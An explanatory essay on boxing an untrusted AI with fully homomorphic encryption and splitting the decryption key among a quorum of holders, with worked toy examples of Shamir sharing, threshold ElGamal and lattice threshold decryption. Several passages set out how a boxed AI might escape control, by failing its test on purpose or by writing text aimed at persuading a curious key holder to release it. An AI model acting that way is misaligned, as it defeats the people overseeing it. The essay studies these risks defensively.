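# Threshold decryption and the division of power over a boxed AI's outputs

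## The encrypted box and its single key holder

A boxed AI works in isolation and can affect the world only through outputs that someone chooses to release. The idea appeals to people who want to use a system they do not trust. A physical box, such as a computer with no network connection in a shielded room, may fail if its builders overlook a way the machine can influence its surroundings. A cryptographic box instead encrypts the AI's computation, which stays unreadable to the machines running it and to anyone watching them until a person with the secret key decrypts a result.

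The key holder alone decides what comes out of the box. Threshold decryption divides that decision among several people. Each holds a piece of the key, and a set number of them must act together before anyone can read any output. Whether this is worth the trouble depends on how the box works and what a single holder can do with it.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

Public-key encryption uses a public key, which anyone may have, to turn a message into a ciphertext (data in encrypted form), and only the matching secret key can turn it back. Good schemes are also randomised, so the same message encrypts differently each time. Someone without the secret key who chooses two messages and is shown a ciphertext of one of them cannot tell which it contains appreciably better than by guessing. Cryptographers call this semantic security.

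Ordinary encryption requires someone to decrypt data before using it. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets anyone run any program on encrypted inputs and get an encrypted result, without the secret key. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos raised the possibility in 1978, and Craig Gentry found the first construction in 2009.

A toy version with whole numbers shows how this can work. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. Encrypting a bit means picking a small random number, odd for a 1 and even for a 0, and adding a large random multiple of 101. A 1 might become 3 + 57 × 101 = 5,760, and a 0 might become 4 + 23 × 101 = 2,327. The key holder decrypts by dividing by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd or even. Adding the two ciphertexts gives 8,087, which has remainder 7. That is odd, so it decrypts to 1, which is 1 XOR 0 (XOR gives 1 when exactly one input is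 1). Multiplying them gives 13,403,520, which has remainder 12. That is even, so it decrypts to 0, which is 1 AND 0. Any program can be built from XOR, AND and a constant 1, so whoever can add and multiply ciphertexts can run any program on encrypted data.

The small numbers 3 and 4 are the noise. Without noise, every encrypted zero would be an exact multiple of 101, and two of them would soon reveal the key. But noise grows with every operation (multiplying 3 by 4 has already produced 12), and once it exceeds half the key, decryption gives the wrong answer. Gentry's remedy, bootstrapping, is to run the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key. This produces a new ciphertext of the same bit with less noise. The encrypted copy is part of the evaluation key, the public material that the computing machines need. Sharing it is safe only if encrypting a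 secret key under its own public key reveals nothing, which cryptographers generally assume but can seldom prove.

### Christiano's scheme

People usually use FHE to let a cloud company process their private data without seeing it. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano (2010) instead used the encryption to protect the world from the encrypted data, which in this case is an AI. His example is a self-improving AI called Hal, which might destroy its makers but might also be clever enough to design a safe AI for them.

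1. The operators encrypt Hal's code under the public key, along with whatever information about the world it needs.
2. They run an ordinary, unencrypted interpreter on the encrypted code. As far as the machines are concerned Hal is only data, and they carry out the same instructions whatever Hal is thinking.
3. After a fixed time the operators destroy Hal and keep one encrypted answer of an agreed length.
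4. They run an automatic test on the answer, still under encryption. The result is a single encrypted bit, pass or fail.
5. The key holder decrypts that bit. If it is a fail, everyone stops.
6. If it is a pass, the operators run the approved AI under encryption, and the key holder decrypts its message and nothing else.

Step 4 is hard because a program must recognise a safe AI even when a hostile one wrote it. Christiano called this test the weak point of his proposal. He also extended the proposal to any problem whose answer a program can check, but left open how to design such tests. If exactly one answer is correct, as with the prime factors of a large number, the AI can only supply or withhold it. If many answers would pass, the AI gains some influence by choosing among them.

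In return, Christiano offers the operators a guarantee that while Hal runs under encryption, it cannot affect its surroundings in any way that a feasible computation could detect. He argues by contradiction. If an encrypted Hal could do something noticeable, such as warm the processor in a pattern or interfere with a nearby radio, an observer could tell it from an encrypted harmless program of the same size by watching for the effect. Semantic security rules this out. Lysandre Terrisse's *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) gives a more vivid example for a related protocol: if a dangerous program could make the computer blow up, the people running it would learn something about the program from the explosion, but they can learn nothing about it.

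Readers of Christiano's post looked for flaws in the scheme. One imagined an AI that signals in Morse code by alternating long and short stretches of work. The reply was that an encrypted program cannot pause, because its sequence of operations cannot depend on its encrypted contents. This constraint is also one reason encrypted computation is so slow. Another reader asked whether an AI that knows its own public key could search for messages whose ciphertexts look meaningful from outside. It could not, as long as the operators keep the randomness used in each encryption secret.

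The guarantee holds only if the AI runs in isolation from the secret key. A machine that uses the key may leak it through side channels such as radio emissions or timing, so the concern is the key holder's hardware rather than the computers running the AI.

The security of most FHE schemes also rests on the assumption that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in spaces of hundreds of dimensions, are hard to solve. The best known of these problems is Learning With Errors, in which the task is to recover a secret from many linear equations that are each slightly wrong. A student could solve exact equations by elimination, but nobody knows a fast method that works with the errors. Nobody can prove that no such method exists either, since the proof would also settle the P versus NP question.

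In late 2026, new results raised the question of how safe that assumption is. Practical FHE schemes mostly use structured lattices, whose repeating pattern shortens the keys and speeds up the arithmetic. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results that its unreleased models had found. The company said the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raise its confidence in unstructured ones, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026). Nobody can use the attack, because it needs a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe, according to researchers who reviewed it for NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). Days later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had also found weaknesses in cryptography that protects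 the internet today. Those weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the newer, quantum-resistant standards. An earlier result was more serious. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one of the company's models significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, in July.

Someone building a box could therefore choose unstructured lattices and accept slower computation. An encrypted copy of a dangerous AI stays dangerous for as long as it exists, because someone who finds a better attack in ten years will not need the key to decrypt it. The operators have to delete the ciphertexts as well as guard the key.

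People usually dismiss the whole idea because the computation would be too slow. *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024) puts the slowdown at between a thousandfold and a millionfold, and *SoK* (Xue, Xin and colleagues, 2025) calls it unclear whether present methods can handle everything that AI systems compute. Christiano later commented under his post that the cryptography was fine but that he no longer endorsed the idea. In the discussion of *AI Safety Bounty for Practical Homomorphic Encryption*, he doubted that even a tenfold slowdown would be acceptable. He also expected widely deployed AI systems to cause plenty of trouble well before such a tightly boxed one could transform anything. These are reasons to doubt that anyone will build the box soon, but they don't settle what happens to the key if someone does.

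### What the key opens

In the six steps above, the key holder decrypts twice, first the pass-or-fail bit and then the approved message. But the mathematics doesn't limit the holder to those two ciphertexts. The operators encrypted Hal, its data, its working memory and its answer under one public key, so one secret key decrypts them all. The holder can read an answer that failed the test, or stop the run halfway and read an intermediate state. The holder can also decrypt Hal's code and run it on an ordinary computer, which amounts to opening the box.

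Ordinary cryptography has little to offer here, because its key holders are usually the people meant to read the data. A hospital that encrypts its records wants its own doctors to read them, and a security proof doesn't cover what happens after they do. With a cryptographic box, the danger starts when the key holder decrypts the AI's output. Christiano's proof covers what the AI can do while it runs, but step 5, in which everyone stops after a fail, is a promise by the key holder. In 2010, a commenter on the post pointed out that a curious key holder might decrypt a bad answer just to see it, and wanted a form of encryption that would allow an answer to be decrypted only if it met the stated conditions.

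So the safety of the box depends on a single key holder, a person or institution that can fail in at least five ways.

An honest key holder can still be persuaded to decrypt an answer by mistake. A colleague might find a bug in the test and argue that the rejected answer was harmless, or an official might report that a rival government is about to run the same AI without a box. The holder might think it over, agree, and decrypt in good faith. A conscientious holder may be more open to this kind of persuasion than a lazy one, since conscientious people listen to reasons.

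Coercion can make a holder go through with a release that they still know is a mistake. The threat may come from a kidnapper or from a court that can order the holder to hand over the key.

A corrupt holder also knows they shouldn't misuse the key, but does so for gain. A buyer may have made an offer, or the holder may want the AI for private use and may have sought the post for that reason. An AI with Hal's abilities would be worth more than almost any bribe ever paid. *FHE Can't Save Us* ranks the concentration of power in whoever controls the keys as a danger comparable to a misaligned AI.

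A key can be stolen however trustworthy its holder is. Because a secret key is a string of digits, a thief can copy it and leave the original in place, and the holder may not notice for years. A thief who also has the ciphertexts can decrypt them anywhere, with no operator present and no test.

Finally, the holder may lose the key in a fire or disk failure, or die without sharing the only password. The AI's outputs then stay encrypted for good, including both the dangerous ones and any useful answers that passed every test. Backups reduce this risk, but each one is another copy that could be stolen.

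A safeguard against one threat can fail against another or make it worse. A careful background check makes bribery less likely but does nothing about burglary. A vault stops burglars, but the holder can still be persuaded to use the key. Keeping no copies makes the key harder to steal and easier to lose in an accident. Christiano suggested destroying the original key and keeping a restricted one that can decrypt only a legitimate output, which he expected cryptographers to be able to work out. The alternative is to keep a full key and make sure that no one person has it.

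### Who reaches the holder first

An AI in a cryptographic box has no channel to the key holder until someone decrypts something, so it cannot talk its way out as boxed AIs usually do in stories. It cannot flatter, bargain with or threaten the holder, or find out whether the holder is wavering. One commenter under Christiano's post remarked that the jailers cannot tell what the AI is doing either, and that it might be sulking.

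The first pressure on the holder must therefore come from other people or from the holder's own wish to see the answer, and neither is weak. Christiano predicted that a boxed AI doing productive work for society would almost certainly be let out "without ever saying anything at all". Everyone near the project knows roughly what is in the box and what it might be worth. After a fail, the holder has a ciphertext that could contain a nearly correct answer, a cure for a disease or a trap, and the failed bit does not show which.

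A key holder could also become frightened without receiving any message from the AI. One commenter worried that an AI might create humanlike minds inside the box, which would die when the operators switched it off. A holder could arrive at the same worry alone, but the AI could not confirm it or tailor it to that person.

This protection is limited because the pass-or-fail bit is itself an output, and an AI can fail the test deliberately. Another commenter thought deliberate failure might be the AI's best move, because disappointed operators could try again with a similar design and more computing power. Although the AI can't make an argument with a single bit, the people around the box will make their own arguments about what it means.

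An AI that has studied the world's data may also know who its key holder is likely to be. It can write its answer for that person in advance, in case they get curious and open it. A holder who opens a rejected output, already under pressure from other people, is then immediately exposed to text that a very capable system may have written to get itself released.

Encryption stops the AI from communicating with people only after it is applied. Christiano imagined encrypting a design that nobody had yet run. Companies, however, train today's large models unencrypted, and staff talk to them for months before release, so encrypting such a model afterwards would not undo anything it had already told them. The pipeline in *FHE Can't Save Us* therefore encrypts training as well. Even then, the AI is cut off only until its first approved answer is decrypted, and from the second run onwards the key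 holder has already read something it wrote.

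## Splitting a key so that only a quorum can use it

Cutting a key into pieces is a poor way to share it. If two people each hold half of a six-digit safe combination, either can open the safe in at most a thousand tries instead of a million. A longer key could make guessing the other half impractical, but losing either half would still lose the key. A better method would make each piece useless on its own and still work if a few pieces were lost.

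*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. Padlocks can enforce this rule, but the scientists would need 462 of them, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method instead gives each scientist a single number, called a share, that is no longer than the secret. This creates a k-of-n quorum, in which any k of the n holders can combine their shares to recover the secret, but k−1 shares reveal nothing about it.

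### Points on a line

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 17, so numbers wrap round after 16 and 13 + 6 makes 2. The dealer, who sets up the shares, picks a random number, here 3, and uses it as the slope of the line 7 + 3x. The first, second and third holders get the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. The secret is the height at x = 0, which nobody receives.

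Two points determine a line, so any two holders can calculate its height at x = 0. For the first and third holders, that height in ordinary arithmetic is 3/2 times the first share minus 1/2 times the third. In arithmetic modulo 17, one half becomes 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which is equivalent to 1. So 3/2 becomes 10 and −1/2 becomes 8. These multipliers, called Lagrange coefficients, depend only on which holders take part, so they can be public. The two holders compute 10 × 10 + 8 × 16 = 228, which is 13 × 17 + 7, and recover the 7.

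The first holder knows that the line has height 10 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 10, a secret of 7 a slope of 3, and a secret of 16 a slope of 11. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the holder has learned nothing about the secret from one share. Wrapping the numbers round matters because, with ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, a share of 10 would show that the secret was below 10.

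For a larger quorum, the dealer uses a curve with more random coefficients. Three points determine a parabola, so a parabola gives a quorum of three, and a quorum of k needs a polynomial of degree k−1. Unlike the encryption around the box, the sharing doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve. A thief with k−1 shares and unlimited computing power could still only guess the key from those shares, but could attack the ciphertexts instead.

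### Decrypting without rebuilding the key

Shamir imagined a company that signs its cheques digitally. Any three executives put their cards into a device, which rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys its copy of the key. The executives have to trust the device to destroy that copy. In *Threshold cryptosystems*, Desmedt and Frankel (1990) objected that whoever collects the shares may keep the key, which is especially bad with public-key encryption because changing a public key is hard.

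Reassembling the key on one machine would be even worse for a cryptographic box, because the same key decrypts everything inside. Whoever controlled that machine would hold the whole key, so the quorum would protect it only until its first use.

Threshold decryption avoids this by never putting the key together. Each holder applies a share to the ciphertext and hands over only the result, a partial decryption. Desmedt and Frankel built their system on ElGamal encryption, which works with powers of a fixed number. A toy version can use the shares from the example above with powers of 8 modulo the prime 103. These numbers are convenient because 8¹⁷ = 1 modulo 103, so exponents wrap round at 17, as the shares do.

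1. **Key generation.** The secret key is 7, and the three holders have the shares 10, 13 and 16. The public key is 8⁷ = 72.
2. **Encryption.** To encrypt the message 14, the sender picks a random number, say 3, and computes a mask, 72³ = 79. The ciphertext is the pair 8³ = 100 and 14 × 79 = 76.
3. **Partial decryption.** Anyone who knew the secret key could recover the mask as 100⁷, since (8³)⁷ and (8⁷)³ are the same number. The first holder instead computes 100¹⁰ = 30 and the third computes 100¹⁶ = 34.
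4. **Combination.** Someone raises these results to the Lagrange coefficients and multiplies them: 30¹⁰ × 34⁸ = 79. That is the mask, and dividing 76 by 79 gives back the message, 14.

Multiplying powers of a number adds their exponents, so the combiner in step 4 carries out the same sum as before, 10 × 10 + 8 × 16 = 7, but in the exponent, where nobody can read it. Recovering an exponent from a power is the discrete logarithm problem, which is trivial modulo 103 but beyond any existing computer when the modulus is hundreds of digits long. The combiner gets the mask for this ciphertext but nothing that would let it decrypt another.

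A dishonest holder could spoil the result by sending a random number in place of 30. Each share therefore has a public counterpart, which for the first holder is 8¹⁰ = 93. The holder has to show that the power that turns 8 into 93 is the same one that turns 100 into 30, without revealing it. To do so, the holder picks a random number w and publishes 8ʷ and 100ʷ. A hash function, which turns any data into an unpredictable number, converts these and the other public values into a challenge, e. The holder answers with z = w + 10e. Anyone can then check two equations:

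- 8ᶻ = 8ʷ × 93ᵉ
- 100ᶻ = 100ʷ × 30ᵉ

An honest holder always passes. A holder who used some other exponent could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, which is practically impossible with numbers of realistic size, so the combiner can throw out a false part, identify who sent it and ask someone else. The random w keeps the answer from revealing the share.

A boxed AI could not run under ElGamal encryption, which lets people multiply encrypted numbers but not add them as well. The box needs a lattice scheme. The noise in such a scheme complicates the partial decryptions, but the keyholders divide the work in the same way.

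### What the holders still have to trust

Whoever combines the parts reads the message first. If the holders send their parts to one another and one of them withholds theirs, that person can read the output while the rest cannot. Publishing every part prevents this, but it also lets everyone read the output, which is risky when the text comes from a dangerous AI. Someone therefore has to decide in advance who will read the output.

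The holders also need to know what they are decrypting, since an ElGamal ciphertext is easy to disguise. Someone who wants to read the pair (100, 76) can double the second number, mix fresh randomness into both, and present the quorum with (9, 60), which looks unrelated. If the holders think it is harmless and decrypt it, they get 28, which is twice the message. Victor Shoup and Rosario Gennaro designed a version of ElGamal that prevents this. The sender attaches a proof about the randomness in the ciphertext, and the holders refuse anything without a valid proof. Someone who has only altered another person's ciphertext can't produce one. Homomorphic encryption can't use this defence unchanged, because it is designed to let people turn ciphertexts into other ciphertexts, so the holders of a box's key would need some other evidence of where a ciphertext came from.

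The standard security proof has a subtler gap, because it assumes an attacker who decides at the outset which holders to corrupt. A real briber would more likely start with one holder and use what they learned to choose the next. Das, Ren and Yang (2026) explain in *Adaptively Secure Threshold ElGamal Decryption from DDH* why the proof doesn't cover this case. The proof uses a simulator that plays the holders' part without knowing the secret key and must publish the counterpart of every share at the start. When the attacker later corrupts a new holder, the simulator must produce a matching share, which would require solving a discrete logarithm. The paper fixes this by adding a second shared secret, which is zero in real use and which only the simulator sets to anything else. Senders encrypt exactly as before, and the scheme's efficiency is comparable.

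Nobody has turned this gap into an attack on threshold ElGamal, so it is a reason to prefer the newer design rather than to distrust the old one. Standards bodies still take the gap seriously. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, is collecting threshold schemes as reference material and lists fully homomorphic encryption among the categories. Submitters must prove their scheme secure against holders who break the rules, and must at least argue that it withstands an attacker who chooses which holders to corrupt as the protocol runs (Brandao, 2025, *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call*).

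None of these schemes can stop k holders from pooling their shares outside the agreed procedure and rebuilding the key. Desmedt and Frankel thought that holders who knew one another might find the temptation "irresistible", and suggested keeping their identities secret and having them send their parts untraceably.

### Counting holders

The strength of a quorum against each kind of failure follows from k and n alone.

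| Quorum | Conspirators who learn nothing (k−1) | Lost shares tolerated (n−k) | Refusals that block a release (n−k+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 5-of-7 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5-of-5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The number of holders who can conspire without being able to use the key, plus the number of shares that can be lost while the key stays usable, is always n−1. In a group of fixed size, requiring one more conspirator for a theft therefore means the group can tolerate one fewer lost share. Five holders can tolerate two conspirators and two losses, or four conspirators and no losses. To tolerate four conspirators and two losses, they would have to recruit two more holders.

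Requiring every holder's share makes it much more likely that the key will be lost. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing a share during the life of the project, independently of the others. A single holder of the whole key would have the same 5% chance of losing it. A 5-of-5 quorum would have about a 23% chance, since losing any one share is enough. The chance falls to about 0.1% for 3-of-5 and 0.4% for 5-of-7. In *Distributed ElGamal à la Pedersen*, Cortier, Galindo and colleagues gave the online voting system Helios a version that works with any k and n. Even so, an association of cryptographers was unable to recover the result of an election in 2025 because it had required every trustee's share.

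Shamir recommended n = 2k−1, as in 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 schemes. The group can then rebuild the key after k−1 shares are destroyed, while thieves who copy k−1 of the remaining k shares cannot. This treats theft and loss as equally bad, which is reasonable for a company's signing key. For a boxed AI, theft could be much worse, because a wrongful release might be impossible to undo, whereas losing the key means losing some useful answers and the computation used to produce them. That favours a k well above half of n.

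A high k can also let one holder block a release. In a 5-of-5 quorum, any holder who thinks a release is a mistake can stop it, whereas in a 2-of-3 quorum the other two can go ahead anyway. But a holder with a veto could also block a good release, to extract a ransom or win an unrelated quarrel. Shamir warned that giving every member a veto could paralyse a group.

In a 5-of-7 scheme, four corrupt holders are too few to decrypt anything on their own, but any three can block decryption by refusing to take part. If decryption requires k of n holders, a group can be sure that k−1 corrupt members will neither read nor block only if n is at least 2k−1, which leaves k honest holders. Better cryptography would not remove this limit because, as Das and colleagues note, no scheme can guarantee both secrecy and decryption when a majority of holders are dishonest.

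All these rules count shares rather than people. Shamir pointed out that a company could give its president three shares, each vice-president two and every other executive one, so that the president could sign alone but three ordinary executives would have to sign together. A box's operators would want to avoid concentrating shares in this way, and would have to watch for it happening by accident, such as when three holders keep their shares in the same bank vault.

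### A key that nobody has ever known

The dealer in Shamir's scheme chooses the secret and so knows it. Desmedt and Frankel also relied on a trusted party to create the key, and wrote that once the shares were distributed "the center can blow itself up". It is hard to be sure that a computer has destroyed its copy of a key. If the dealer of a box's key kept a copy, the dealer could decrypt the AI's outputs without the quorum.

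*A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party* (Pedersen, 1991) describes how the holders can create the key together. Each holder deals out a secret of their own, and the key is the sum of these secrets. In the toy example, the first holder might choose the line 4 + x, the second 9 + 11x and the third 11 + 8x. Modulo 17, these add up to 7 + 3x, the same line as before. The first holder's share is the height of this line at x = 1. To compute it, they add their own line's height there, 5, to the heights the other two holders send them, 3 and 2. The total is 10, the same share a dealer would have given them. The first holder knows only their own line and a single point on each of the others, so the key stays hidden from them.

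To form the public key from the same contributions, each holder publishes 8 raised to their own secret, and the product of the three results is the public key, 72. The holders exchange sealed commitments before opening any of them, since otherwise the last to publish could see the other contributions and choose one that produced a public key whose secret they already knew. They also publish 8 raised to each of their slopes. With both sets of published values, everyone can check that the heights they receive lie on the sender's line, and can expose a sender who hands out inconsistent shares.

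Later work found that a few dishonest holders can still bias the key. They can follow the protocol until they see what the public key will be and then, if they dislike it, get one of themselves disqualified so that a different key results. They don't learn the secret key this way, but the key is no longer perfectly random, which undermines the original proof. Katz observes in *Round-Optimal Fully Secure Distributed Key Generation* that in most protocols of this family, one corrupt participant can either bias the key or prevent the group from creating one.

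The bias seems to matter little in practice. Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007), in *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, proved that Pedersen's protocol is still good enough for some threshold schemes, and *Aggregatable Distributed Key Generation* extends the result to a broad class of encryption and signature schemes. Blocking key generation matters even less for a box, because the operators have not yet encrypted anything and can dismiss the person responsible and start again. Blocking the quorum after the AI had run would be more serious.

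### Refreshing and replacing shares

A key may have to last for years, and shares stolen years apart still work together. A thief who copies one share today and another in four years can use a 2-of-3 key. Shamir had already proposed a remedy, which is to draw a new line through the same secret and hand out new shares, but in his version somebody had to know the secret to draw the line.

In 1995 Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues showed in *Proactive Secret Sharing* how the holders can refresh their shares without learning the secret. Each holder picks a random line that passes through zero at x = 0 and gives every holder the line's height at that holder's position. If the three slopes are 2, 9 and 11, the lines add up to 5x modulo 17. The holders add the heights they receive to their old shares, which changes 7 + 3x to 7 + 8x. The shares change from 10, 13 and 16 to 15, 6 and 14, but the secret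 and the public key stay the same. A thief with the first holder's old share and the third holder's new one would compute 10 × 10 + 8 × 14, which is 8 modulo 17 instead of the secret, 7.

If the holders of a five-year secret refresh their shares every week, a thief has one week instead of five years to steal k shares. An intruder who is inside a holder's computer during a refresh gets both the old share and the new one, so Herzberg and colleagues count that holder as corrupt in both weeks. The intruder might also have copied the key that protects the holder's messages, and could then keep reading new shares after losing access to the computer. The holders therefore replace those keys at every refresh too. If the intruder announces a false replacement key, the others receive two conflicting announcements with valid signatures from the same holder, which proves a break-in.

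Refreshing the shares protects against a thief who steals them gradually, but it does little against persuasion or bribery, because holders who agree to misuse their shares will use the current ones. Later refreshes also make no difference once a thief has obtained k shares from the same week, because the thief then has the key.

The 1995 protocol also needs k−1 to be less than half of n. The 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 quorums qualify, but 5-of-7 does not, although a box's operators might prefer a quorum like that. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) extended proactive sharing to groups with a dishonest majority. These protocols are easy to get wrong. *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov, Nikova and Preneel, 2007) found that an attacker who moves from holder to holder could defeat two common ways of renewing shares, and proposed fixes.

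Losses add up over the years just as thefts do, so the holders also need a way to restore a missing share. Suppose the second holder's disk fails after the refresh. Sending over the other two shares, 15 and 14, would reveal the whole key to the second holder, so the other two holders first agree on a random line that passes through zero at x = 2, say 4x − 8, and add its heights to their shares. They send the results, 11 and 1. The second holder's position is halfway between theirs, so the missing share is the average, 6. The random line changes the height everywhere except at x = 2, so the second holder learns only the missing share.

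Appointing a new member works in much the same way. The existing holders pick an unused position, such as x = 4, and compute the newcomer's share at that position without revealing their own. Removing a member is harder, because the others can't make that person forget their share. Shamir noted that a departing executive's share is gone only when even the executive can no longer access it. The others can, however, leave that person out of the next refresh, after which the old share can't be combined with the new ones.

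An old share still works with other shares from the same week. If any k holders, past or present, have kept theirs, they can rebuild the key, so Herzberg and colleagues have everyone erase their old shares after each refresh. Nobody can verify that the others have done so. A backup system may keep a copy unnoticed, and a dishonest holder may keep one on purpose. But not everyone has to comply. Once n−k+1 holders have erased their shares from a given week, at most k−1 remain, which is too few to rebuild the key. That takes three holders in a 3-of-5 quorum and two in a 2-of-3 quorum.

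## Threshold decryption of homomorphic ciphertexts

An ElGamal quorum is safe because each holder hides a share in an exponent, where nobody can read it. The lattice schemes under which a boxed AI could run have no such exponents. Their decryption is little more than multiplication and addition, so it is easy to split among holders, but the partial results reveal far more than the message. For about a decade the known remedies made either encryption or decryption slow, but cryptographers have had much faster ones since 2025.

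### Splitting a noisy ciphertext

In these schemes the secret key s is a list of numbers, usually small ones. A ciphertext is a pair (a, b), where a is a list of random-looking numbers as long as the key and b is a single number:

b = ⟨a, s⟩ + Δm + e

Here ⟨a, s⟩ is the sum of each number in a multiplied by the matching number in s. The message is m, the noise is e, and the scale factor Δ makes the message large enough to distinguish from the noise. To decrypt, the key holder subtracts ⟨a, s⟩ from b, which leaves Δm + e, and rounds to the nearest multiple of Δ.

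A toy scheme might use arithmetic modulo 1024 and Δ = 256, so that a message can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Suppose the key is s = (3, 2) and the ciphertext is a = (100, 37), b = 123. Decrypting it starts with the product ⟨a, s⟩, which is 100 × 3 + 37 × 2 = 374. Subtracting this from b gives 123 − 374, which is 773 modulo 1024. The nearest multiple of 256 is 768, or 3 × 256, so the message is 3 and the noise is 5.

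Suppose two holders have the shares (200, 667) and (827, 359), which add up to (3, 2) modulo 1024. The first computes 123 − (100 × 200 + 37 × 667), which is 500. The second computes −(100 × 827 + 37 × 359), which is 273. The two parts add up to 773, which rounds to 3, without anyone putting the key together.

However, everyone who saw the two parts can also work out that the noise was 5. A lone key holder also sees the noise at every decryption, but this does no harm because that person already has the key. In a quorum, it puts the key at risk because only the noise protects it. Anyone who knows the noise can correct the slightly wrong equations of the Learning With Errors problem. An observer subtracts 773 from 123 and learns that 100x + 37y = 374 exactly, where x and y are the two numbers in the key. Another decryption might give 21x + 60y = 183, and solving the two equations gives x =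 3 and y = 2.

The shares leak in the same way. Passelègue and Stehlé point out in *Low Communication Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption* that each holder's part is an exact equation about that holder's share, so enough parts from one holder reveal the share.

Anyone who saw the partial decryptions of a box's output could quickly recover the quorum's key. With one commonly used set of parameters, the key has 1,024 numbers and each ciphertext carries a single bit, so a page of 3,000 characters takes 24,000 ciphertexts. Each ciphertext gives the observer one equation, and about 1,024 equations are enough to compute the whole key. The observer would have that many by the end of the second line of text and could then decrypt everything else in the box.

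### Drowning the noise

In the oldest remedy, noise flooding, each holder adds a large random number to their part before publishing it. *Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE* (Asharov, Jain and colleagues, 2012) called this "smudging" and used it to build an efficient threshold version of lattice-based FHE.

In the toy scheme, rounding still works as long as the total noise stays below 128, so each holder can safely add or subtract up to 60. If the first adds 41 and the second subtracts 17, the parts become 541 and 256. They add up to 797, which still rounds to 3. An observer sees a total noise of 29 and can't tell how much of it was there originally.

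A corrupt holder knows their own random number and can subtract it, so in the worst case only one honest holder's number hides the noise. If that number lies between −60 and 60 and the observer is left with 63, the original noise must have been at least 3. With a noise of 5, the total exceeds 60 in 5 cases out of 121, or about 4% of decryptions.

NIST asks for about 40 bits of statistical security, which limits such leaks to roughly one part in a trillion, so the flood has to be around a trillion times larger than the noise. Δ must be larger still to keep the message readable, and the modulus must grow with it. *Ajax* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) puts the moduli of basic flooding schemes at 80 to 128 bits, compared with 53 bits for its own scheme. A large modulus with little noise also makes the lattice problem easier to solve, so the key has to be longer.

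These larger parameters apply to the whole computation as well as the decryption. A precaution the holders take at the end would therefore slow every step of the AI's run, which already takes the most computation.

Flooding also conflicts with Shamir's sharing. In the toy scheme the combiner adds the parts, so both holders must participate. In a k-of-n quorum the combiner first multiplies each part by a Lagrange coefficient, and coefficients such as 3/2 become large numbers in modular arithmetic. Modulo the prime 1021, one half is 511, because 2 × 511 = 1022, so 3/2 is 512. If a holder has added a flood of 11, multiplying it by 512 gives 527 modulo 1021, about half the modulus, which destroys the message.

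Cryptographers published two solutions in 2018. One is to clear the denominators. If the holder adds only even numbers, multiplying the flood by 3/2 always gives a whole number, so a flood of 22 becomes 33. With n holders, the flood has to be a multiple of (n!)², where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. This multiple is 36 for three holders and about 25 million for seven. The published bound for seven holders adds about 40 bits to the modulus.

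The other solution is to share the key so that the holders never need to multiply. The simplest version splits the key separately for each possible quorum, into pieces that only need to be added. A 5-of-7 group has 21 possible quorums, and each holder belongs to 15 of them and so keeps 15 pieces. In an 11-of-21 group, each holder would need 184,756 pieces. More sophisticated constructions avoid this rapid growth, but a box with seven key holders could do without them.

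### Enlarging the ciphertext at the last moment

In 2023 Dahl and colleagues introduced Noah's Ark, a system that keeps flooding from slowing the main computation. It runs the encrypted program with small, fast parameters. Just before decryption, it bootstraps only the final result into a ciphertext with a much larger modulus while keeping the noise small. The larger modulus leaves room to add enough flooding noise.

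Threshold decryption is still slow. Zyskind, Zarchy and colleagues report in *High-Throughput Universally Composable Threshold FHE Decryption* that a single decryption takes hundreds of milliseconds on a 128-core machine, and they estimate that one such machine can do about three a second. At one bit per ciphertext, a page of text would take about two hours and a million characters of program code about a month, although the holders could shorten that by buying more machines.

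This may already be good enough for a box. Two hours is not long to wait for a page that could be dangerous, and Noah's Ark has strong security. It withstands malicious holders, who may break the protocol in any way, and the honest holders can always finish the decryption. This requires that fewer than a third of the holders be corrupt, which means at most two in a group of seven.

### Removing the noise without seeing it

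In the newest protocols, the holders remove the noise while it is still split into shares, rather than hiding it under more noise. They do this with multiparty computation (MPC), in which several parties compute on secrets split among them without any party seeing the secrets. Hu and colleagues' protocol is simple enough to follow in the toy scheme, where the holders have the parts 500 and 273.

1. **Isolating the noise.** Each holder reduces their part modulo 256, which gives 244 and 17. These are shares of the noise, because 244 + 17 = 261, which is 5 modulo 256.
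2. **Fetching a mask.** Earlier, the holders prepared a random number that neither of them knows. Here it is 90, shared modulo 1024 as 700 and 414. Modulo 256, these shares are 188 and 158.
3. **Opening the masked noise.** Each holder adds the numbers from the first two steps and publishes the result, 176 and 175. Modulo 256 these add up to 95, which is the noise plus the mask. Since the mask is random, 95 reveals nothing about the noise.
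4. **Subtracting the noise.** The first holder computes 95 − 700, or 419 modulo 1024, and the second computes −414, or 610. These are shares of 5 modulo 1024. The holders subtract them from their original parts, which leaves 81 and 687.
5. **Opening the message.** They publish 81 and 687, which add up to 768. That is exactly 3 × 256, with no noise left.

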